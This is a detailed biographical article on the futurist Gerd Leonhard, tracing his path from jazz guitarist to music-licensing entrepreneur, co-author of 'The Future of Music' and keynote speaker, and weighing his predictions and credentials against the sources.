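# Gerd Leonhard: From Musician to Futurist and Keynote Speaker

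## How did a jazz guitarist come to run an internet music company?

Gerd Leonhard is a German futurist, author and keynote speaker who lives in Zurich. A futurist studies possible futures and speaks or advises about them for a living; the title requires no licence or degree. A keynote is the main invited talk at a conference or company event, and the speaker is usually paid. According to *Gerd's Story*, the biography on his website, Leonhard has spoken at more than 2,000 events in over 70 countries. He now talks mostly about technology and humanity, especially AI. Before that, he worked in the music business as a guitarist, a teacher, an event organiser and finally the head of an internet company. Most published accounts of those years trace back to Leonhard himself or to the agencies that sell his talks, and they disagree about dates.

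### Bonn, Boston and San Francisco

Leonhard was born in Bonn in 1961 and was working as a guitarist by the age of 12, according to *Alumni Pioneers Advancing In Cyberspace*, a profile in the summer 2001 issue of Berklee College of Music's alumni magazine. He took courses in theology and the social sciences at the University of Bonn, then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 1985 to make a career in music. There he won the Quincy Jones Award, which made him eligible for a full scholarship to Berklee, in Boston. He received a diploma in jazz performance, magna cum laude, in 1987.

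The programme for Berklee's *Senior Guitar Recital* (1987), which Leonhard gave on 30 November that year, survives in the college archive. He opened with classical pieces by Villa-Lobos and Leo Brouwer, then played the standard "How High the Moon" coupled with a piece of his own, and after the interval turned to tunes by Wayne Shorter and Freddie Hubbard. The six players came from five countries. A footnote describes the recital as partial fulfilment of the requirements for a Bachelor of Music degree, which is a different qualification from a diploma. Perhaps he enrolled for the degree but took the diploma instead. The diploma is the safer claim, since his own biographies also list it.

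Sources disagree on when he arrived in the United States and when he won the award. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* biography gives 1982 for his arrival and 1985 for the award. *Gerd Leonhard*, a biography on the site of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also gives 1985 for the award, while his own profile on the video site Dailymotion gives 1986. The earliest of these accounts, in Berklee's magazine, says he arrived in 1985 and won the award after that, but doesn't give a year for the award. An award in 1986 would leave him little more than a year in Boston before a senior recital, so 1985 looks more likely for both. Arriving in 1982 would allow a more ordinary length of study, but only later biographies give that date.

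After Boston he returned to San Francisco and played in the US and abroad. The alumni profile describes him as "sharing the bill" with Miles Davis, Pat Metheny and the Yellowjackets. New Artist Model's *About the Authors*, a biography on the site of his later co-author David Kusek, specifies that he played opening sets for major acts, including Davis. During this period he also founded Guitar Concepts, which taught guitar by video, organised international workshops, and ran a booking agency and several small recording and production companies.

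Later biographies lengthen this period. Leaderonomics' *Gerd Leonhard And His Magic Crystal Ball* (2018) says he spent ten years as a musician and producer in San Francisco, which cannot be right if he returned to Europe in 1992, as the alumni profile says.

### Freiburg and Brussels

Back in Germany, Leonhard became co-director of the Jazz and Rock Schule in Freiburg and worked on EuroPop Days, a trade fair, conference and festival meant to bring Europe's music business together. The alumni profile says he developed and produced the event, and the biography on Kusek's site calls him its executive producer. The trade magazine Music & Media (1996), covering the second edition in May 1996, called him the event's consultant and the managing director of a firm named Music Workz.

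The commercially important part of that edition went badly. Leonhard told the magazine that the conference, the clubs and the audience had exceeded all expectations, "but the trade fair found disappointingly little interest." Attendance suffered because the organisers had reserved the first two days for professionals. Machgiel Bakker, the magazine's reporter, thought the deeper problem was that the event addressed European themes while most attendees did business in only one country. The best-attended panel, on A&R (finding and signing artists), dealt largely with the British scene.

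Leonhard advised the European Commission on the cultural industries over roughly the same years, 1993 to 1996 according to the biography on Kusek's site. He described the work most fully in *Q&A with Gerd Leonhard, CEO of Licensemusic.com*, an interview with the Streaming Media reporter Scott Bass from about the winter of 2000–01. He said he was an expert adviser for three years on music industry development, employment and technology, and helped hand out public seed grants. For the grants, he said, he saw "thousands of music-related business plans", a number that comes only from him. He concluded from the plans that music on the internet would sell better to businesses than to consumers, because the rules between businesses were clearer and the customers actually paid.

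### Two permissions for one song

He wanted to build a licensing business. Licensing recorded music is difficult because each recorded song carries two copyrights. According to FindLaw's *Opportunities and Obligations of Music Use on the Web*, one covers the song itself and usually belongs to a music publisher, while the other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record company. A producer who wants to use the recording in a film needs a synchronisation licence from the publisher and a master use licence from the record company. Either owner can refuse, ask for more money or not reply.

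Leonhard's solution was LicenseMusic.com, which offered pre-cleared music. InternetNews' launch report, *Licensemusic.com Offers Music Site for Creative*, defined this as music whose recording and publishing rights someone has already negotiated, so that a buyer can license it at once. Record labels, publishers and production-music libraries supplied the tracks. Customers could search by style, mood, tempo, language, country or instrument and listen to whole tracks. They then entered their project details to get a price, paid, and downloaded the file or ordered a CD.

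The company's pricing system was cleverer than its search. Licence fees depend on how the music is used. A song over the opening credits costs a different amount from the same song over the closing credits, and worldwide distribution or a cable broadcast changes the fee again. Leonhard told Bass that the company had built an engine around some 250,000 kinds of licensing deal. Bass, who had tried it, was struck by how the price changed on the screen as he adjusted the variables. Leonhard offered "Portuguese girl on the beach in Havana" as a search that would return something, but admitted that the keyword search was not very sophisticated yet. Big customers could phone and describe what they wanted.

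Suppose a producer finishing an independent film needed a slow song for the closing credits. Before such a service existed, she would find a candidate through a friend or in a record shop, then find out who owned the recording and who owned the song. She would contact both owners, describe the scene and the planned distribution, and wait for two quotes. If the publisher agreed but the record company did not, she would start again with another song. According to the biography on Kusek's site, getting a licence under the old system took six weeks on average.

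With LicenseMusic.com she filters the catalogue by tempo and style, plays a few tracks against the scene, and enters "closing credits" and "worldwide". The site quotes a fee of, say, $2,000, Leonhard's figure for an average film that wasn't a huge project. He said his licences usually cost around half the normal price, so the old route might have cost her $4,000 plus any lawyer's bill. She pays and downloads the track the same afternoon. Leonhard told Bass that finding and buying a track took 15 minutes on average. The later biography gives the time as two hours, which is still far quicker than the old route if that really took six weeks.

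Karen Morrow, the music supervisor on the film *Company Man*, had last-minute gaps to fill during a tight post-production schedule. She used the site to preview tracks and get their cost and credits, as she recounts in Widescreen Review's *While Consumer Online Music Sites Struggle, Professional Use Thrives* (2000).

Producers could save money only if they were content with what was in the catalogue. The site was unlikely to help anyone who wanted one famous recording. Leonhard knew this. He told Bass that Hollywood made only about 300 major films a year, and that their producers could afford to hire Santana or Ry Cooder. His market was mid-level independent producers and, even more, makers of corporate videos and websites. Web-based uses and corporate customers accounted for 70 per cent of sales.

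### What the company claimed

Sources differ on when the business began. Leonhard told Bass that he had got into it "almost five years ago", or about 1996, and the biography on Kusek's site says LicenseMusic served clients from that year. The alumni profile says he founded a forerunner, Online Music Library, in 1997. In a later interview, reprinted in New Artist Model's *The Future of Music*, he said he ran LicenseMusic.com from 1998. The earliest record, a report by Sarah Woodward in the advertising trade magazine *SHOOT* from autumn 1999, says the site went live in January 1999. That is the best date for LicenseMusic.com itself, with the earlier years as preparation. Leonhard had formed its parent firm, Online Music Company, with two venture capital firms, Tannen Media Ventures and Artsalliance.

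Woodward reported that Getty Images, the large supplier of stock photographs and film footage, had bought a minority stake in the company. She did not give the price. The two companies would promote each other's catalogues, and Leonhard guessed that 20 to 30 per cent of Getty's customers could become his, since people who buy pictures for a production tend to need music too. He said the site would eventually suggest music to fit a video clip that a customer had just bought.

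By the winter of 2000–01 the company was claiming 50,000 tracks from more than 175 labels and publishers, licences from $50 to $5,000, customers in around 25 countries, and 50 to 100 new customers a day. A press release on SoundtrackNet (2000) about a deal with DreamWorks Music Publishing raised the number of labels and publishers to over 200. (It carries the date January 2000 but mentions films that came out late that year, so it probably belongs to January 2001.)

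All of these figures come from the company itself. In autumn 1999 Leonhard told Woodward that about 16,000 tracks were online, that his staff were adding 500 a day, and that he wanted a quarter of a million "very quickly". At that pace the site would have held roughly 200,000 tracks a year or so later. It held 50,000, an average of fewer than 100 new tracks a day, so the growth he described to the press did not last. Some of the gap may have been deliberate, since Leonhard said the company turned away around 90 per cent of what it received.

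The press didn't test the claims much either. The January 2000 Widescreen Review article is promotional copy in which LicenseMusic.com records "one sale after another" while consumer music sites flounder. The audio magazine Stereophile ran much of the same material but attributed the sales claims to the company. Eighteen months later, the Berklee profile repeated the quotations nearly word for word, as if Leonhard had just said them. By then the dotcom crash had changed the market he was describing.

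### The end of LicenseMusic.com

Leonhard told Bass that the company was "about 18 months" from making a profit, which meant the middle of 2002. It needed investors willing to wait, and it was a bad time to look for them. Musicbank, another San Francisco music start-up, had Universal Music Group among its backers and licensing deals with all five major record companies. It laid off 19 of its 61 employees and then shut, as HITS Daily Double's *Musicbank Closes Doors* reported. LicenseMusic.com was much smaller, with six employees in the summer of 2001, four of them musicians.

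The account of how LicenseMusic.com ended comes from Leonhard himself, who has said little about it. He has given 2001 as his last year running the company; according to the biography on Kusek's site, it served clients until 2002. He calls himself a "successfully failed .com paper millionaire" on his website, meaning that his shares were once worth a fortune he never collected. He told Leaderonomics, "I went bankrupt with my Internet company," but did not name the company. He later ran another music start-up, Sonific, so he may not have meant LicenseMusic.com. It remains unclear whether LicenseMusic.com went through a formal bankruptcy, sold its catalogue or simply stopped trading.

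Getty Images, Leonhard's former investor, pursued the same idea after his firm was gone. In 2007 it paid $42 million for Pump Audio, a music-licensing company, and then opened its own service with more than 20,000 pre-cleared tracks and prices from $25, as Selling Stock's *Getty Images Launches First Music Service* reported. That was less than half the catalogue LicenseMusic.com had claimed six years earlier. Leonhard has said that as a businessman he was "always five to 10 years too early with ideas". The dates here support that, though being early does not by itself explain why a company fails.

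According to the IAPP biography, he moved back to Europe in 2002, after the crash and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It was his second return, which may be why some short biographies leave out the first. He had already told Bass that people would come to pay for music by subscription, as they did for cable television. In 2003, while still "recuperating from the dotcom craziness", as he put it, he and Kusek began to write down his views on where the consumer side of the business was going.

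## What did "The Future of Music" predict, and what came true?

Berklee Press published *The Future of Music: Manifesto for the Digital Music Revolution* in January 2005. The book is under 200 pages. Kusek, the co-author, had helped develop MIDI, the standard that lets electronic instruments and computers exchange musical instructions. He had also founded the music software company Passport Designs, and by 2005 he was running Berklee's online school.

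Worldwide record sales fell 7 per cent in 2002, to $32 billion, and another 7.6 per cent in 2003. Record companies blamed people who swapped songs for free over file-sharing networks such as Napster and Kazaa. Kusek and Leonhard thought the companies had mistaken the record business for the music business. They argued that people were listening to more music than ever, and that the problem was selling it on plastic discs.

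### From performance to product and back

In an extract that Berklee's alumni magazine ran in summer 2005, Kusek and Leonhard describe music before recording as a service. Musicians played in hotels, churches and private houses, every performance was different, and only the people present could hear it. The gramophone, which Emil Berliner invented in 1887, turned the performance into an object. Musicians shortened their pieces to fit the disc, and the companies that sold the discs came to control the business. Kusek and Leonhard argue that people buy a record mainly to "tag" a song they like, so that they can hear it again. Once a network can supply any song at any moment, they reason, nobody needs the tag, and paying for access makes more sense than paying for ownership.

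File sharing already gave people that access, but it paid musicians nothing. Kusek and Leonhard wanted to charge for it instead of trying to stop it, and they had two precedents. Radio stations pay collecting societies such as ASCAP and BMI for a blanket licence, one fee that covers a whole catalogue. Cable television companies began by capturing other people's broadcasts and passing them on without permission. They ended up paying a compulsory licence fee, meaning that the owners had to accept the money and could not refuse the use. By 2005, according to the extract, 85 per cent of Americans were paying for cable. (The extract credits the Supreme Court with that fee. It was Congress that created it, as Kusek said when Douglas Dixon interviewed him that August.)

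"The Future of Music" was less convincing on whether file sharing hurt sales. It said there was no direct proof, and suggested that counterfeit CDs could account for most of the decline. By the book's own figures, counterfeiters made about 175 million more discs in 2003 than in 2001. At $15 each, those discs would have been worth $2.6 billion, while the legal market shrank by about $4.8 billion. Counterfeits could therefore explain most of the decline only if nearly everyone who bought one would otherwise have paid full price. The case for a licence doesn't depend on this, because if people are going to share files anyway, a fee brings in money that lawsuits don't.

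If selling copies no longer brought in much, musicians would need other income. Kusek and Leonhard proposed a company that would act as label, manager, publisher, merchandiser and tour organiser, and split all the income with the artist. The artist would keep the master recordings and lease them to the company for a limited time. The company would release two or three songs at a time and see who liked them before spending more, whereas record companies traditionally financed many albums in the hope that one would sell in huge numbers. EMI's deal with the singer Robbie Williams already looked something like what they proposed.

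### Who compared music to water?

"Music like water", the title of the first chapter, means music supplied like a utility, always available for a small regular fee. Leonhard (2008) thanks David Bowie for the phrase in the credits to *Music2.0*, a later collection of essays. Bowie had told the New York Times in 2002 that music would become "like running water or electricity", as Fortune (2016) recalled, and advised musicians to get ready for a lot of touring. The following year, Leonhard (2003) put "music like water" first in *8 predictions for the Future of the Music Business* and told record labels to think of themselves as utility companies.

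Kusek and Leonhard took Bowie's idea that music would become like water and added a way to pay for it. Maloney (2017) makes the same distinction in *Music as Water*, a paper on what people use music for, writing that the two "echo" Bowie but argue from economics. They also had a major disagreement with Bowie about copyright. In the same interview, quoted in the Slashdot post *David Bowie on Music, Copyrights, Distribution*, Bowie was "fully confident" that copyright would be gone in ten years. A licence fee depends on copyright, because without it there would be no rights holders to pay. Leonhard's friend Jim Griffin had the idea of a shared "pool of money" earlier, and Leonhard credits him too.

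### Two dollars a month

Kusek and Leonhard calculated that if half of the world's active internet users paid $2 a month, the industry would collect $500 million a month. That implies 250 million payers out of 500 million users. The yearly total would be $6 billion, about a fifth of what recorded music then earned. They also suggested a sliding scale, from $3 or $4 in rich countries down to 25 cents in the poorest.

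The multiplication is correct, but the "half" is an assumption. The best reason "The Future of Music" gives for it is that the fee could be part of an internet or phone bill, so people would hardly notice it. Leonhard had made a similar point in his interview with Bass a few years earlier. He had seen figures suggesting that 40 per cent of cable subscribers never watched, but kept paying in case they wanted to. A flat fee works for the seller because these people offset those who use the service all day.

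Monthly fees now bring in more than half of recorded-music revenue. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the body that represents record companies worldwide, put that revenue at $31.7 billion in 2025. Paid subscriptions supplied 52.4 per cent of it, and 837 million people used a paid account. Dividing subscription revenue by the number of users gives the figures in the right-hand column.

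| | Kusek and Leonhard's sum | Paid subscriptions in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | 250 million | 837 million |
| Industry income per person per month | $2 | about $1.65 |
| Industry income per year | $6 billion | about $16.6 billion |
| Share of recorded-music revenue | about 20% (of revenue at the time) | 52.4% |

Subscribers pay more than the $1.65, because IFPI counts only wholesale money, the part that reaches labels, distributors and artists, as Music Business Worldwide's *Global recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY* (2026) explains. Several people can also share one account, so the price on the bill is a good deal higher than $2. Several billion people are now online, and 837 million is far less than half of them. The industry passed the $6 billion by charging a smaller share of a much larger public considerably more than the book proposed.

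### Access arrived about ten years late

The central prediction was right. Streaming, both paid and ad-supported, made up 69.6 per cent of the industry's revenue in 2025. Leonhard had predicted this before the book. When Bass asked him in the winter of 2000–01 whether subscriptions would spread, he answered, "Definitely subscription." He said that "in as little as five years" people would get magazines, internet access, phone service and entertainment on one bill. He guessed that music would cost $5.95 to $15.95 a month, which was closer to actual subscription prices than the $2 in the book.

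His dates were much too early, even if "as little as" five years allows for some delay. In a June 2004 essay he predicted that within "three to five years" people would be able to reach their music anywhere and owning it would be a handicap. Subscription services did exist. In early 2005 he was writing about Napster To Go, which offered unlimited downloads but worked only on Windows, and most people did not want it. As late as 2014, CDs were still the industry's main source of income and Spotify had 15 million subscribers, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*.

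The 2014 figure also contradicts a bolder forecast. According to Publishers Weekly's review, "The Future of Music" predicted that CDs and record stores "as we know them" would disappear within the next decade. Sales of physical formats rose 8 per cent in 2025, and vinyl grew for the nineteenth year in a row. Leonhard did allow that owning records would survive as a pastime for collectors.

### No government imposed the licence

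Leonhard detailed the blanket licence in a manifesto he wrote at the Midem trade fair in Cannes in January 2006. Each user, or the company providing the connection, would pay roughly €3 to €5 a month. Every track would carry a unique identifier so that software could count its use. Up to a tenth of the money would cover running costs, and the rest would be divided according to use, with half going to the owner of the recording and half to the owner of the song. Anyone who released new music would have to make it available to the system. Governments would help set the rate and then stop intervening.

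Leonhard was careless with some of his figures. His example for Germany has 85 million people paying €4 each, but the country had fewer people than that. A year earlier, he had noted that about 80 million Germans paid some €70 a year for public broadcasting and put the total at "over half a billion euros", when it comes to about €5.6 billion.

He expected governments to step in within 12 to 18 months, starting in Europe. Three years later he was still making the case at a conference described in Berklee's *The Marketing Is the Message*. An Isle of Man official there presented a plan to give the island's 80,000 people unlimited legal downloads by adding about $1.50 a month to every internet bill. No country later adopted a compulsory flat fee for file sharing.

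Streaming services got their music by negotiating with its owners instead. The result is much the same for listeners, and Leonhard wrote in *Exponential Change*, a post looking back from about 2020, that what we have today "is indeed 'Music Like Water'". He is right about access, but the plan was also for everybody to pay and for no owner to be able to refuse a licence, and neither happened. The ability to refuse mattered a great deal to record companies because it also let them set their terms.

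### The labels survived

Kusek and Leonhard wrote that the big record companies could survive only if music remained a product. Leonhard titled a guest column that April "The Record Industry as We Know it is Dying", and for years he seemed to be right. The value of recorded music fell by a third between 2004 and 2011, according to Rethink Music's *Rethinking Music* (2011), and IFPI's figure for 2014 was just $14 billion. Revenue then rose for eleven years in a row. Of the four major groups Kusek and Leonhard named, only EMI has gone. Universal, Sony and Warner are still the three majors, and they now charge for access to the catalogues they used to sell.

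The phrase "as we know it" makes a forecast hard to prove wrong. The labels do work differently now, and they license more than they manufacture. But the authors meant that control would pass to other companies, and on the whole it didn't.

*The Future of Music* also overestimated how much the industry would grow. It predicted that a service-based industry would be many times larger than the old one, while Leonhard's 2003 list said three times. Alper's *Global Recorded Music Revenues Top $30 Billion* reports that the 2025 total is the highest since 1999, but after adjusting for inflation, the industry still hasn't returned to its former size.

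### Would artists do better?

This is harder to judge, because IFPI's totals count artists and their labels together. Artists do combine touring, merchandise and licensing, but many did so before 2005, and the examples in "The Future of Music" were existing companies. It is unclear whether the flat fee could support what Leonhard, by 2009, was calling a new middle class of musicians.

The blogger Pliable (2005), an early critic and himself a small publisher, accepted in *Music-like-water* that the utility model was coming but expected the utilities to act as gatekeepers. He said that Amazon already charged small specialist publishers extra to list their books, and that a composer in his position would earn more "clearing tables in a fast food joint".

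Leonhard's own figures give some idea of who was right. Taken at face value, the German pool would be €340 million a month, or €306 million after subtracting a tenth for costs. He thought two million songs would be plenty for one country. With that many, the average song would earn €153 a month, half of it for the recording. A band that owned thirty average recordings would get about €2,300 a month from Germany, enough for one member to live on. But a system open to everyone would take in more songs. Rethink Music counted thirteen million tracks licensed for digital use by 2011, and with that many in the pool, the same band would get about €350 a month. Most bands would get less, since a few hits pull the average up.

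Leonhard warned in 2005 that the new system would not be a "built-in goldmine", because every musician in it would be competing for the same listeners' time, a problem he called "digital Darwinism". He still argued that exposure always leads to revenue in the end, and he was about to test that claim with a company of his own.

### Sonific

Leonhard founded Sonific in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 with Gunnar Ostergren, who ran the technology. Private investors funded the company. Sonific made a widget, a small music player that people could add to their own web pages by choosing a song from its library and pasting in a few lines of code. Visitors could then hear the whole song for free. By June 2007 the library held 200,000 licensed tracks, mostly from independent labels and distributors, according to the company's press release in Hypebot's *Sonific Songspot Widget Adds 125K Songs To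 Library* (2007). Leonhard said that several million would follow, including some from the major labels.

They didn't follow, and Sonific suspended its service on 1 May 2008. Leonhard blamed the major labels. In a statement quoted in Digital Media Rants' *snapshot 4/22/08* (2008), he wrote that when he asked them for licences, they demanded large cash advances, a minimum payment for every stream, free shares in the company and "utterly bizarre usage restrictions". Meanwhile, many start-ups were streaming the same music without a licence.

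Other companies had similar trouble. Pandora, the internet radio service, had shut out British listeners that January. Its founder, Tim Westergren, blamed minimum rates per track that advertising could not cover, the legal news site Out-Law reported. David Leibowitz of Ezmo, a European music start-up that folded in March, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that labels gave their limited time to services with proven business models, large audiences or a big company behind them, none of which Sonific had.

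The technology journalist Andrew Orlowski was less inclined to blame the labels. Leonhard had also admitted to a "lack of solid revenue modelling", which Orlowski translated as "no income" in *Futurist's music widget goes titsup 2.0*. He wrote that attention is not revenue and that it is nearly impossible to charge an audience that can get music anywhere. He liked the product and called Leonhard generous and big-hearted. He thought that being completely legal had probably doomed Sonific, and pointed out that YouTube had not cleared the rights first.

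The two explanations are compatible. The labels wanted guaranteed money, and Sonific could offer only a share of future revenue. Better licences might not have saved Sonific. TotalMusic had backing from Universal and Sony, but it also closed its music widget within a year, as Hypebot's *TotalMusic, Tunepost And Ruckus Shut Down* (2009) reported.

Sonific's failure is evidence against Leonhard's belief that exposure turns into income. It is much weaker evidence about the flat fee, since Sonific's listeners paid nothing and no network paid for them. It supports the book's complaint that the majors' control over licences held back legal services, and it shows how much Leonhard's plans depended on a compulsory licence that he didn't have.

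Orlowski ended by predicting that people would pay a small monthly amount to the telephone company and nothing to anyone else, which is close to what Kusek and Leonhard had proposed. On the day Digital Media Rants reported Sonific's closure, it also reported that Sony BMG had licensed its music to Nokia, then the world's largest maker of mobile phones. Nokia would include a year's access to the music with certain handsets.

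## How did he turn commentary on music into a career as a futurist?

After returning to Europe, Leonhard founded ThinkAndLink in March 2003 to find money and partners for new ventures, and a month later he became chief executive of a second business, Media Futurist, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography. ThinkAndLink also produced the innovation awards at Popkomm, a music trade fair in Berlin, and Leonhard chaired them from 2004 to 2006. By January 2008 he was working from Basel.

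"The Future of Music" won Leonhard admirers even in the record business. In a testimonial that the agency Speakers.com still displays, Ged Doherty of Sony BMG's British company wrote that the book "basically said that the record business was terminally ill" and that Leonhard had "shaped our thinking". Other industries had reason to listen to him, since people could copy films, newspapers and books almost as easily as songs. In December 2010, he told nearly 500 people in Doha that the internet had upended film, television, radio, games, publishing and news as well as music, according to Zawya's *ictQATAR Connected Speakers Series Featured Renowned Media Futurist* (2010).

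He called himself a media futurist throughout these years. A New York Times article that Leonhard (2013) excerpted on his blog quoted him and called him "a self-described media futurist in Basel."

### Books as free samples

Between 2007 and 2011, Leonhard put out four books on media, all without a conventional publisher. He released the first, "The End of Control", free online, chapter by chapter, as Hypebot reported. In the introduction, which his co-author Kusek reprinted on New Artist Model, he told media companies to "Give Up on Control". He argued that restricting copies won't earn enough because anyone can copy digital content, and that companies have to earn people's attention, which is scarce. He now dates the book to 2007, but his profile on Dailymotion gave autumn 2008, and he labels the free summary version 2009. The dates may differ because the book was published serially.

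"Music 2.0" (2008) collects essays and blog posts from 2003 to 2007 about how music companies would work once they sold a service. Leonhard published it himself, in print and as a pay-what-you-like PDF, according to the blogger mindboosternoori (2008). In the introduction he wrote that "my crystal ball did okay on many occasions", and fairly cited the major labels' decision to drop DRM, the software locks that stopped people copying songs. He also reprinted his eight predictions from 2003 and noted that, "amazingly enough", they still held true. One was that the collecting societies would probably fade away, but they still collect royalties today.

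Leonhard sold *Friction is Fiction* through Lulu, a print-on-demand service. Biographies date it to 2009, but he kept revising it, and the third version is from May 2010. The "friction" is any hurdle a company puts between people and what they want so that it can charge them to get past it. Leonhard (2010) argued that companies should remove these hurdles, sell access cheaply to almost everybody, and then offer paid extras such as high-definition concert recordings.

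*The Future of Content*, a Kindle e-book of 73 pieces, followed in October 2011. Leonhard (2011) argued that a paywall is an "attention wall" because it turns readers away before they have grown to like anything. He said publishers should first win a loyal audience and then sell it context, community and convenience. The book repeats some material from *Friction is Fiction*, including an open letter advising Warner Music on how to reinvent itself. In the letter, Leonhard mentioned that he had already presented some of the ideas to another major music company.

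Leonhard did not expect to make a living from his books. In 2010 he charged $60.40 for the colour edition of "Friction is Fiction" and apologised for the price, but he gave away nearly everything else, including more than 65 slideshows and 100 videos. He wrote that his income came from keynotes, seminars, advisory work and coaching chief executives. He was following the advice he gave musicians. He liked to cite the writer Kevin Kelly's rule that when copies become free, you have to sell what can't be copied. In Leonhard's case, that included speaking in person at companies' events.

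Exposure worked much better for Leonhard as a speaker than it had for Sonific, his music-widget company, probably because speaking clients have event budgets, whereas Sonific's listeners paid nothing. A speaker also needs only a few dozen clients a year. Leonhard's career shows that exposure can bring in revenue for people who have something expensive to sell, which most musicians don't.

### From media to everything else

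In October 2011 he started another venture, Green Futurist, and added climate change, renewable energy and "sustainable capitalism" to his topics under the new theme "from ego to eco". In a video recorded in October 2012, Leonhard (2013) forecast that companies would move from "hyper-competition" to "hyper-collaboration" and that sustainability would become the default. He used the same theme in a talk for The Do Lectures, arguing that companies had worked alone in the past and would now have to work together.

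"From Ego to Eco" was also supposed to be a book, but it may never have appeared. London Speaker Bureau Asia gives its publication date as 2012, while MMA Global, a marketing trade body, announced it for May 2013. It is missing from both the book list that accompanies the Do Lectures talk and *Author of 5 Books*, the current list on Leonhard's website. The website list has seven titles, including "The Future of Business", a collection by more than 60 contributors for which he wrote a chapter. It also omits "Broadband Culture", an earlier project that he planned to publish mainly as a phone app.

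The chapter in "The Future of Business" was about humans and machines. He developed that subject into "Technology vs. Humanity" in 2016, and it has dominated his talks since.

### What the speaking business sells

The Futures Agency, the company behind Leonhard's talks, is a Swiss GmbH (limited company) that he owns and runs, as he explains in *Discover and create your preferred future*. It supplies keynote speakers, whole event programmes, training, films and consulting for executives. It also published a 2019 paperback of his book "Technology vs. Humanity".

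Agencies usually describe it as a global network of futurists. Leading Minds, which books him, says he founded it in 2007, but Champions Speakers says he was already its chief executive in 2004. Leading Minds says it has more than 40 members, IAPP says over 30, and a 2023 biography says over 50. In "The Future of Content", Leonhard thanked his "colleagues" there, including the futurists Ross Dawson, Glen Hiemstra and Rohit Talwar. Since Leonhard owns the company, "network" seems to mean a list of other speakers he can call on.

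A client can also book him through an outside bureau. Premiere Speakers Bureau says it usually checks that he is free, puts a temporary hold on the date, issues a contract with the fee and cancellation terms, and then arranges travel and equipment. It promises the same price as booking direct, which implies that its share comes out of the speaker's fee.

Among American agencies, Gotham Artists lists Leonhard at $20,000 to $30,000 a talk, while AAE Speakers Bureau and Executive Speakers both list him at $30,000 to $50,000. British prices are lower, with Inspirational Speakers listing £10,000 to £20,000. These are asking prices, and what clients pay is private. Online talks can cost nearly as much as talks in person. Raise the Bar, another British agency, takes only £1,000 off its range of £15,000 to £20,000, although an online talk saves the speaker a flight and perhaps two days of travel.

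Forty talks a year at $20,000 each would bring in $800,000 before commissions, travel and staff. It is not known whether he gives forty a year at full price, but his own totals suggest that he has given more than forty a year of some kind. London Speaker Bureau Asia's biography, from about 2012, gives a total of over 1,300 engagements since 2003, and Raise the Bar's, written during the pandemic, gives "nearly 2,000" since 2004. The difference works out to around 80 a year between the two biographies, which is a heavy schedule but possible. All the totals seem to come from Leonhard or his agents, and nobody has published a list of the events.

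The audience figures are harder to believe. The older biography gives a total of 200,000 listeners, or about 150 a talk, a plausible size for company meetings and conferences. On his website, Leonhard now claims more than 2,000 talks and an audience of over 3.5 million. If both biographies are right, the 700 or so later talks drew an average of about 4,700 people each, roughly ten times the crowd in Doha. He may now be counting people who watched online.

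### Which credentials check out?

Nearly every biography repeats that the Wall Street Journal called Leonhard "one of the leading Media Futurists in the World". The agencies that give a date say 2006, but they don't give a headline or a reporter, and a search for the phrase turns up more biographies but no article. Berklee's alumni magazine and Leaderonomics also printed it without citing the original. The Journal may well have written it, since old newspaper articles can be hard to find, but until someone produces the article, it is a claim by Leonhard and his agents.

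Wired's British edition ranked Leonhard 88th in its top 100 for 2015, but later descriptions exaggerate the honour. Leonhard (2015), in *I'm #88 on the Wired (UK) top 100 influencers list!*, reproduced the entry, which praises his client list. He describes the 100 as the most influential people in Europe, and the biographies repeat this. But It's Nice That's *WIRED reveals technology's top 100 most influential figures* (2015) described it that August as a list of people working in technology, with Oliver Samwer of the start-up investor Rocket Internet first and Apple's design chief Jonathan Ive second. Ranking 88th in European technology is respectable, but it is a narrower honour than "one of the most influential people in Europe", the headline on Leonhard's website. Champions Speakers dates the list to 2006, possibly by confusing it with the Wall Street Journal quotation.

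The same website lists Leonhard as "#7 in the global ranking of futurists", while Speakers.com lists him at 21. Neither site states who did the ranking, when, or how, so the numbers are worthless as evidence.

Some of his press coverage should also be read with care. *KI-Entwicklung und Regulation* (2025), an interview on the site of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a leading Swiss newspaper, links to the paper's rules for native advertising, which is paid material laid out like an article. An interview of that kind doesn't show that the newsroom sought him out. The New York Times quotation is better evidence that journalists seek him out, even though it includes the word "self-described".

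### The move into film

Leonhard launched The Future Show, a web series, on 28 April 2014. According to ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, episodes lasted four to seven minutes and explained new technology to consumers and business people. Leonhard curated the agency's leadership summit that year. In 2015 he made a slower, 28-minute film about humans and machines to go with his chapter in "The Future of Business". Leonhard (2015) called it a "contemplation" and credited the new style to his producer and art director, Jean Francois Cardella.

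Many short films followed, some for clients such as the telecoms company Telia. He reports on *Filmemacher*, the film page of his website, that the most popular one, on digital transformation, has had over 3.5 million plays. In 2021 he made "The Good Future" on Lanzarote, where he often works. In a keynote of the same title, he argues that the technology to solve the big problems largely exists, and that growth should no longer be the only measure of an economy.

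"Twice Upon a Time" came out in 2022. In *Love the Future*, Leonhard (2025) links to it in a warning that AI, genetic engineering and quantum computing could be "heaven if used wisely, or hell" if used with evil intentions. He presents both films as part of a campaign to "rebrand the future", modelled on the "I Love New York" advertisements of the 1970s. Leonhard thinks people who expect a bad future help bring it about, so a hopeful film is meant to do some good in itself, which makes the films more advocacy than forecasting.

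They also supply material for the talks. In what he calls a "super-keynote", Leonhard speaks in front of specially produced video, animation and sound. The format gives clients more of a show than a slide presentation would, and gives him a reason to employ a film team. Gerd.TV, the video site he launched on 8 July 2026, collects films, weekly shows and full-length keynotes. The library is free, as most of his books were, but viewers have to sign up.

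### "I observe the future - I don't predict it!"

Leonhard presents this sentence on his website as his method. He told Leaderonomics that he looks about five years ahead and works backwards, and that most foresights are obvious to anyone who takes the time to look. He told the internet radio network VoiceAmerica that his work is increasingly "nowist", meaning about the here and now. So he looks for something a few people are already doing and asks what happens if everybody does it. Napster's users wanted all music available all the time, and he was right that everyone else would too.

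Leonhard makes predictions, often with deadlines. In early 2010 he told Warner that its share of advertising revenue was "dead-certain" to bring in real money within 18 to 24 months, but CDs were still bringing in more in 2014. In a piece he reprinted in "The Future of Content", he called Spotify "Doomed" without a compulsory public licence. Spotify has survived without one. In 2013 he told the New York Times that language barriers would "completely evaporate" within five years. Machine translation had improved a lot by 2018, but people were still hiring interpreters.

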